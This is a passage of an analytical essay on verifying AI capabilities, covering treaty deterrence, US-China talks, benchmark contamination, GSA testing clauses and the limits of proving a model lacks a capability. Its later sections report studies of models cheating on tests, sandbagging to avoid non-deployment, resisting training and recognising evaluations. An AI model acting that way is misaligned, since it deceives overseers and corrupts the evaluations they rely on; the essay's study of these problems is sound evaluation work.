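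The formula assumes that a state loses its gain when it is caught, as a state does if it has to dismantle a hidden missile. A trained model is different, because its owner can keep a copy. Take a gain three times the loss and a 90% chance of detection, which is well above 75%. If every detection comes in time, cheating has an expected value of −0.6 L. Now suppose that a third of the detections come too late, so that the state still pays the penalty but keeps the gain. It then keeps the gain 40% of the time and pays the penalty 90% of the time:

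0.4 × 3L − 0.9 × L = +0.3 L

Cheating is now worthwhile, even though the monitors catch as many violations as before. If every detection came too late, no detection rate would deter a state whose gain from cheating exceeded its loss.

Negotiators can influence both what a state gains by cheating and what it loses if caught. A state that breaks a cap gains a capability its rival has agreed not to build, while a state that breaks a duty to declare gains only secrecy, since it may train whatever it likes. A duty to declare can therefore work with much weaker monitoring than a cap, unless secrecy itself would let a state build a permanent lead. Raising the loss is harder. Daley suggests stricter inspections or suspending market access, but the United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so it can't use those restrictions as a new threat.

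The deterrence condition also clarifies the trade-off between transparency and security. In this invented example, the gain is three times the loss and all detections come in time, so the monitors need to catch more than 75% of violations.

| What the inspected state provides | Violations caught today | Violations caught with better analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Written reports | 30% | 45% |
| Reports and power readings | 60% | 80% |
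| Reports, power readings and network taps | 85% | 95% |

Today the rival needs the network taps, so the two states can't reach a deal if the inspected state will provide only power readings. Better analysis could make the power readings sufficient and a deal possible. But the same analysis might also let the rival work out a laboratory's research schedule from its power use. The inspected state may then withdraw the readings and offer only written reports, which catch 45% of violations. Daley's pessimism depends on secrets becoming easier to extract at least as fast as violations become easier to detect. Joint tests could measure both rates, so they are a better use of the next few years than arguing about which is faster.

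### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to launch an AI dialogue between the US and Chinese governments, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, which held its first session during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

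After Xi's state visit later that month, the White House announced that the two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and would set up a communication channel for incidents (Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026)). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two results from the Chinese side. Before the visit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

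The governments announced the incident channel without specifying which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, so it faces the same trade-off between transparency and security.

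On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is the closest the talks have come to capability claims. If both countries tested in the same way, each could at least understand what the other meant by a result. But exchanging methods doesn't require either side to share results or let the other test its models. A state that wanted to hide a capability could also use what it learned about its rival's tests to prepare a model to do badly on them.

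Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump also said he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI, but when an interviewer asked what these were, he replied that they had not gone into definitions.

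Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Monitoring would be difficult anyway, because a foreign observer can see a missile launch but not whether an officer or a program approved it. Even when an officer gives the approval, one who approves every recommendation within a second is involved only in name. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "limited" extent, even after five years of serious effort.

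None of the announced results verifies a capability. Neither country agrees to declare a training run, reveal a test score, open a data centre or submit a model to the other's testers. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He points out that the United States leads in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Under those conditions, the leader fears giving away its advantage and the follower hopes to overtake it, so neither has much reason to accept inspectors.

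The incident channel does fit the sceptics' advice to sign only agreements that would survive cheating. Each country has its own reasons to warn the other about a runaway AI agent, especially if the other might mistake the agent's actions for a deliberate attack. If one country stays silent about an incident, the other is no worse off than it was without the channel, provided it has kept monitoring for incidents itself.

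## Does a test score predict how the system will perform for the buyer?

The benefits agency has an advantage over a rival state, because its vendor wants the sale and will usually let it try the product. Many buyers choose a product from the scores in a brochure without trying it. Those scores can be true and still mislead them. The model may have seen the questions in training, some questions may be faulty, or the vendor may have picked its best results or tested the model with a harness that the buyer won't have.

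### Questions the model saw in training

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 40 of which were in the training data. A model that solves 95% of those 40 and 60% of the rest scores 74%. The agency's applications have never been online, so even if they are no harder than the test tasks, the agency should expect the model to handle only about 60% of them correctly.

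SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks CAISI ran on DeepSeek's model, tests whether a model can fix 500 real bugs in open-source software. The original fixes are public. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, announced that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

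A buyer can rarely find out what a model's training data contained, but it can compare the model's scores on old questions and on new ones of similar difficulty. A much lower score on the new questions would suggest that the old ones were in the training data. But someone has to write the new questions, and an agency that does so may as well base them on its own work.

### Faulty questions

OpenAI's audit also closely examined 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that reject correct repairs. OpenAI chose the problems where faults were most likely, so this rate doesn't show that most of the benchmark is faulty. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole set.

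If those 82 tests rejected every correct repair, a perfectly skilled model would score about 84%. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, so the benchmark may have had little room left to show a difference between them. Faulty tests can also reward memory over skill. For example, a test might require a function name that the task description never mentions. A model that remembers the original repair would pass, but a good programmer would fail.

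Moving to a newer benchmark doesn't necessarily help. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, and found faults in about 30% of its 731 tasks.

### Results the vendor picked

Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. Models gain or lose points with each vote, and developers advertise their rankings. The study found that a handful of companies could test several versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. (The site's operators disputed parts of the study.)

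Picking the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if all 27 versions are equally good. Suppose each score has a random error of about 10 points either way (a standard deviation of 10). The highest of the 27 will on average be about 20 points above the true value by luck. If the versions really do differ, choosing the best one is ordinary product development, and part of the higher score is real. The vendor can remove the part due to luck by retesting the winner on fresh votes and publishing the new score.

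Vendors can also choose which benchmarks to report, as DeepSeek did when it left out the three on which its model trailed most. A government buyer may have too few numbers, since most vendors that filled in FactSheets for American local governments gave no performance results.

### A harness the buyer won't have

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9% in a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

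OpenAI announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only with the second harness. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models. I think a buyer could reasonably use either score, depending on what it is buying. A company that runs GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's service with those features switched on has some reason to use the higher score. An agency that buys from a contractor may get the same model inside the contractor's software, without those features, so it should ask which harness produced the advertised score.

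### From more code to finished software

Even in the right harness, a score usually covers only one step of a job. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of programmers using AI. Coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

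One plausible reason is that people still have to review the code, fix what it breaks and decide what to build, and these steps haven't sped up as much. Similarly, if applicants to the benefits agency wait six weeks because there are too few caseworkers, software that sorts applications in two seconds instead of two days will shorten the wait by only about two days. The agency should therefore measure how long applicants wait and how many decisions are wrong, as well as how often the software sorts correctly.

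### Building a test from the agency's own work

The agency can avoid most of these problems by testing the system on its own applications. It draws a random sample from last year's files, including the badly scanned ones, and keeps them from the vendor. Two experienced caseworkers independently decide the right answer for each. If they disagree, the case may have no clear answer, so they resolve the disagreement or drop the case before the test. If the agency drops too many cases, it will test the system only on easy ones. The agency then runs the exact product it would receive, with the settings and cost limit in the contract.

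Suppose that the vendor claims 90% and the system gets 82 of 100 applications right. The agency needs to know whether the system is really worse than advertised or just had a bad day. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit the result. With p as the measured rate, n as the number of tasks, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

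For p = 0.82 and n = 100, this gives a range of about 73% to 88%. The claimed 90% is outside that range, so the claim fails. A system that was truly 90% accurate would score 82% or lower only about 1% of the time. At 82% accuracy instead of 90%, the agency would have 800 more mistakes a month on 10,000 applications.

The system got 328 of 400 right, or 82%, which gives a range of 78% to 85%. If it had got 41 of 50 right, which is also 82%, the range would have been 69% to 90%, too wide for the agency to rule out the vendor's claim.

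An agency can reject a vendor's claim and still want the product. If its current process gets 70% right, it might be happy with 82% at a lower price. The agency should decide what score it needs before it sees any results and write that number into the contract as an acceptance threshold. Otherwise both sides will be tempted to argue afterwards about whether the result is close enough.

Suppose the agency accepts any system that gets at least 85% of the test right. It would like to accept systems that are truly 90% accurate and reject those that are truly 80% accurate. How often it makes a mistake depends on the size of the test:

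| Applications in the test | Chance of rejecting a 90% system | Chance of accepting an 80% system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 19% |
| 100 | 4% | 13% |
| 300 | Under 1% | 2% |

Three hundred files seems a sensible test size for this decision. If two caseworkers each spend half an hour on every file, preparing the test takes 300 hours. That's a lot of work for a small office, but a system that is 80% accurate would make 1,000 more mistakes every month than one that is 90% accurate. Several agencies with similar forms could also share one test if they kept it from vendors.

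Under a single threshold, all mistakes still count equally. The agency should set a much stricter threshold for errors that could lead to a family being refused money, and include extra files where such errors could occur so that it has enough to measure the error rate. It can report those results separately so that the extra files don't distort the overall accuracy figure.

### Pilots and retests

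A test on last year's files can miss problems that arise in this year's work. In a pilot, the agency runs the system on live applications while caseworkers continue to make every decision, then compares the system's answers with theirs. This would reveal trouble with a new form or a sudden rise in applications after a factory closes. In a second stage, the caseworkers see the system's suggestions. Some may begin to accept them without reading the file, so the agency should include a few cases where it knows the suggestion is wrong and check whether caseworkers catch the error.

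A result also applies only to the version tested, and a vendor may change the model without telling anyone. When the agency does learn of a change, it should run both versions on the same applications and look at the ones where their results differ. Suppose the old version got 82 of 100 right and the new one gets 72. If the agency treated these as two unrelated tests, the 10-point gap could easily be chance. But suppose the new version fixed 4 of the old version's mistakes and made 14 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3% of the time, so the agency would have good reason to keep the old version.

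Regular retests can catch unannounced changes, but they also produce false alarms. A 90% system fails the 100-application test 4% of the time, so with fresh applications each month it has about a 39% chance of failing at least once a year. After one failed retest, the agency should therefore run a larger test before suspending anything.

### How US agencies got a right to test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, set the general policy in its April 2025 memo M-25-22, which tells agencies to test AI products before choosing one, as far as practicable. In December 2025 OMB added a memo on language models to carry out an executive order requiring agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning truthfulness and political neutrality. The December memo relies heavily on vendors' documents, such as system cards, so an agency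 that followed only its disclosure rules would still depend on vendors' self-reports.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, went further in March 2026 with a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The clause would have let the government run automated tests at any time, using its own benchmarks, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". The contractor would have had to provide the tools for these tests, and the government would not have had to reveal its questions or methods.

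This right deals with contamination, selective reporting and unfamiliar harnesses. The vendor can't train on questions it has never seen or choose which results count, and the government tests the harness it actually uses. Running a test does show the questions to the vendor's system, but the draft made benchmarks government data, which contractors may not use for training. (It doesn't help with faulty questions. Those are the buyer's own responsibility, and secrecy makes them harder for anyone else to spot.)

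The March draft also asked the contractor to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the new model and the old one before replacing the old one. The government would have at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, which is enough for the side-by-side comparison described above. The draft required the contractor to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially worsened the system's performance or truthfulness.

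GSA published a revised draft of its proposed AI contract clause in June after strong criticism from industry. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the draft kept the government's right to run unannounced tests with undisclosed benchmarks. The government would have to reveal the benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against the contractor. The revision also required GSA to give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

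The final clause, which GSA issued on 28 September 2026, keeps the testing right and the seven-day notice of harmful changes. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes it as reserving the government's right "to conduct automated assessments of the LLM" for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses. The article mentions no new duty to disclose the benchmarks. The government may now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the contractor had dealt with performance problems.

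The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November. The clause is a "class deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. GSA has promised a formal process with another round of public comments, so the testing right could still change.

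The clause covers only products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, so it wouldn't apply to an older kind of sorting software. It also sets no minimum accuracy. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), GSA replaced the earlier demand for truthful, neutral systems with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. A vendor that advertised 90% accuracy and delivered 82% could well have made reasonable efforts. The government might suspend the system, but it would have a much stronger claim to a refund if the order specified 90%.

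GSA's clause also caps the vendor's liability for the cost of removing a system after termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. On the benefits agency's $2 million contract, that would be at most $500,000.

### Vendors' objections

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, objected in August to the secret benchmarks in the June draft. It argued that a company could work hard to meet the government's principles and still lose its contract because it had interpreted them differently. It expected companies to raise their prices to cover that risk, and said small ones might not bid at all. The association accepts that the government has a reason to hide individual questions, since companies could otherwise build models to pass them. It asked for a general description of the benchmarks, fixed when the contract is signed,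 and a reasonable time to correct failures.

For an accuracy test, the agency could tell bidders that it will use 300 randomly chosen applications, how it will mark the answers, and that the pass mark is 85%, but keep the applications themselves secret. This seems a fair compromise, because vendors could estimate their chances of passing without learning anything that would help them cheat. The government would lose some freedom to test for problems nobody foresaw when the contract was signed, but it could still use tests for those problems to start an investigation, though not to end the contract.

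Firms that build products on someone else's model raise another objection. In the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), contractors argue that they can be responsible only for what they control, and that they can't guarantee a model's neutrality or make its developer disclose information. They want protection from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate.

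This objection is strong when a rule requires facts that only the developer knows. It is weaker against a performance test, because the buyer can measure how well the whole product works without those facts, and a contractor whose chosen model fails can look for a better one. But the objection undermines the seven-day notice. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor may depend on the model's provider to learn about changes, in which case it can't report a change unless the provider discloses it.

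Too many notices could also be a problem. The June draft defined a material change to include any modification that "could affect" a system's trustworthiness, security or operation. The Association for Competitive Technology replied that modern software changes many times a day and that almost any change could affect something. An agency that received hundreds of notices a week would stop reading them, so it would probably learn more from a short automated test every week or month.

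Civil-liberties groups worry about abuse by the buyer. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but says she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means and that people could understand it very differently (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with its vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, though still some (Will, 2026). An agency can reduce this suspicion by setting the marking rules in advance and letting an outside auditor see the questions, which would also help catch faulty questions.

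### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

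A European benefits agency will therefore get a specific claim from the vendor, something GSA's clause doesn't require. But the provider of a benefits system normally assesses its own compliance, and an accuracy figure measured in Lisbon may not hold for applications in Helsinki. The Act doesn't give each public buyer a general right to run secret tests whenever it likes. EU model contract clauses, which buyers may use voluntarily, help fill this gap by providing for agreed accuracy levels and audits.

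European and American agencies can each negotiate for the contract term they lack. A European agency needs permission to test the system on its own applications throughout the contract, and an American agency needs a stated accuracy figure that the vendor must meet.

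## Can testing show that a model lacks a capability?

The benefits agency can buy its system once it has seen enough correct answers. A regulator or a rival state often wants to establish that a model lacks a capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, and has to rely on the model's failed attempts. Those failures are some evidence, but they can't rule out success with more tries, better tools or further training.

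Suppose that half the models that reach a testing centre can do some dangerous task, and that the centre's methods bring out the capability in 70% of those that have it. No incapable model passes, so a pass settles the matter. After a failure, the chance that the model has the capability is:

P(capable | fail) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

Testing methods that worked on 95% of capable models would reduce the chance of a missed capability to about 5%. Repeating the same test might not reduce it at all, because a capable model that failed in a poor harness will probably fail in it again.

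### What a run of failures proves

If a model succeeds on a share p of its tries, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make the observed failures less than 5% likely. After 10 failures, the highest rate they can't rule out is given by:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 26%

A model that succeeds on a quarter of its tries would fail ten in a row about 6% of the time. After a longer run of n tries, all failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the model's success rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 failures to bring the limit down to 1%. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try.

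| Failures in a row | Highest true success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show that an attacker's chance of success is below 5%, a tester needs about 58 failed attempts for every try the attacker could make. For an attacker with 100 tries, that is about 5,840 attempts. UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt on its simulated network with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so the tests would cost about $500,000.

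These figures assume independent runs, so they overstate the evidence when a tester repeats the same few tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a tester runs ten tasks 30 times each and the model fails every time, that is strong evidence about those ten tasks. But an attacker can choose other tasks, and the model might still be able to do as many as 26% of similar ones.

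The margin of error also doesn't account for the effect of the harness. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on buffer overflows in its first harness and 71% in the next. Thousands of runs in the first harness would have measured the 5% very precisely without showing that the model could reach 71%.

### Tests that are too easy

A test can also fail to set an upper bound because the model does too well on it. METR measures a model's "time horizon" by timing skilled people on software tasks and fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. To estimate it, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including long ones that the model mostly fails.

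METR's test suite had too few long tasks to measure the upper limit of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can do. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. If a treaty had set a limit of 40 hours, the result would have been consistent with both compliance and a violation.

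Longer tasks would help. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. But METR usually times tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them, and each attempt at a 16-hour task takes two working days. If models keep improving quickly, they may pass the new tasks soon after METR finishes timing them.

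Analysts must also choose how to fit the curve. In March, METR (2026) tested several reasonable alternatives. Most lowered recent estimates of the 50% horizon, while many raised estimates of the 80% horizon. A treaty limit set in hours would therefore have to specify the formula as well as the tasks.

A limit measured on one kind of work does not apply to another. METR (2026) reported that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve viewing a screen and using a computer than on software tasks, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. A tester who tried only screen tasks would have badly underestimated the same models' programming ability.

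### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's next difficulty was cheating. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

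| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. The middle figure is so uncertain because excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

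If a model cheats to get an answer, the run doesn't show whether it could have worked the answer out. A buyer who wants a lower bound on the model's capability should count the run as a failure, to be cautious. For an upper bound, the cautious choice is to count it as a success, but then METR's test gives no usable limit. If a treaty restricts hacking, the cheating might itself be evidence of the forbidden skill.

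METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model wasn't far beyond the best existing ones. This reasoning is sensible because several different measures would have to be wrong in the same direction for the conclusion to be false. But some of the evidence came from the developer, and a trend can't rule out the sudden jump that a safety limit is meant to catch.

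### Models that underperform on purpose

These problems can arise even when nothing is done to lower the score on purpose. A low score may also be deliberate, which is called sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) separates cases in which a developer causes the underperformance from cases in which it emerges from what the model has learned, and excludes ordinary mistakes and refusals on safety grounds.

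There is some evidence that models can underperform without any developer intending it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In one test, the model was not told to do badly, but it learned that a high score would lead to an unwelcome consequence, such as the developer not deploying it. The released version of OpenAI's o3 model misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, and its reasoning suggested that it was at least partly trying to avoid the consequence. A version from earlier in its training misbehaved in 1.7%. The researchers designed the test to give the model a reason to do badly, so the rate is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current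 AI systems don't game their tasks for any very long-term goal.

Testers have had trouble detecting sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by UK AISI, one team prepared five models. Two sandbagged in some tests, and the other three were honest but had harmless quirks that made them look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, changing the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

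The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had declared every model honest.

The training was more useful for finding an upper bound on capability. After training on a single correct example from the same test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Examples from other tests didn't work. Some honest models also improved, so improvement didn't reliably identify a sandbagger. That matters to someone checking whether a model is deceptive, and the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that sandbagging could be a sign of other deception. But a party checking a capability limit mostly wants to know how well the model can perform, and any improvement helps it find out.

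Five models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate how often such methods work. Taylor and colleagues also trained their sandbaggers to underperform, and a model that underperformed without such training might be easier or harder to catch. A later study, *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the kind of training used to recover abilities matters. It built models that could resist reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training reinforces its successes. However, monitors detected these models, and training on worked examples quickly recovered their abilities.

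In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* also reported consistent internal differences between models working honestly and models sandbagging. These differences might one day help testers recover a withheld capability, but testers would need access to the model's internals to use them.

Developers have the same problem with their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in adversarial tests without detection when the company instructed it to. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it", as quoted by Transformer. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra sandbags without being instructed to, but a relying party can't treat OpenAI's failure to notice sandbagging as strong evidence that there was none.

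### Models that recognise a test

To behave differently in tests, a model first has to recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

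This measurement also has an elicitation gap. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, so they chose questions separately for each model. Other questions might reveal more awareness.

A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked how often o3 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. During a stretch of training meant only to improve its capabilities, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests but stayed at zero in capability tests. The often-quoted 20.6% is therefore a reason to distrust tests of a model's behaviour more than tests of its skill. However, broader reasoning about how a task would be graded or monitored became more common in both kinds of test.

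Written reasoning also shows only the awareness of being tested that a model puts into words. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo, said that when a model mentions a test in 20% of runs, testers have to ask how far they can trust the other 80%. Different measures of awareness barely agree with each other, according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), so a low figure on one is only mildly reassuring.

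Test awareness affects results unevenly. *SayDo* (2026) tested whether models that control robots would carry out hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. Across all the models, awareness didn't appear to influence outcomes systematically. Models can also misread a test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests but was wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the relevant samples, according to Forkast.

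*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that once testers have shown that a model's behaviour depends on the test setting, they should narrow their claims, whatever the cause. A tester might then write that a model failed a set of tasks "under conditions it could probably recognise as a test", without claiming to know what it would do in other conditions. This narrower claim is less satisfying for a regulator, but it's accurate and shows which test to ask for next.

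### How developers word their limits

Developers have to use this imperfect evidence to decide what to say about danger thresholds. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level for hacking. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at this level could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its security and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules. By the time it released Astra on 3 September, it had concluded that the model met the threshold.

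"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence honestly and makes a gap in the evidence a reason for caution. If OpenAI had waited for proof before adding safeguards, a model with Critical capabilities would have had weaker protection in the meantime. But developers can hardly ever rule out a capability in a leading model, so a regulator who always required them to do so would impose safeguards on many harmless models.

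OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) said the company was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High, the level below Critical, for hacking and for biological and chemical risk. This wording commits OpenAI to safeguards without stating exactly what the models can do. For AI self-improvement, however, the card made an unqualified upper-bound claim that none of the models reached High. This is a stronger claim than METR made in June, when it said only that it didn't believe GPT-5.6 Sol met the Critical level. OpenAI had its own evidence, but METR's horizon estimates can't support so firm a claim.

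In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true, because a model might help a capable group do something known without helping it create anything new. The admission was against Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes the judgement somewhat more believable. But the line between substantial help and a novel weapon is hard to draw, so anyone relying on this judgement should ask which test results would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion.

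### Evidence that can support a limit

When a model fails a test, the most direct way to strengthen the evidence that it lacks the capability is to train it on correct examples and test it again. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this when they suspect sandbagging. The tester needs permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack, and a correct example to train it on. UK AISI warns that such training may be infeasible for messy, open-ended tasks where nobody can easily demonstrate a perfect answer. Training may also teach the model a capability it didn't have. That hardly matters for an open-weight model, because an attacker could train it the same way, but the result may overstate what customers could get from a closed model they can't train.

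A safety margin can cover some of what the tester missed. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The test has a margin of error of 5 points, better elicitation might add 20, and new tools might add 10 before the next test. The model should then score no more than 25%:

60 − 5 − 20 − 10 = 25

If a developer could show that better elicitation would add at most 5 points, it could ask for a limit of 40% instead. This rewards careful testing, which a developer under a capability limit otherwise has little reason to do. But the allowances can be wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 in its better harness, which is more than the 35-point margin here.

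Simpler precursor tasks can give earlier warning than a test of the whole attack. Imagine an attack with ten steps, each of which has to succeed. (The steps are independent in this example, and the numbers are invented.)

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

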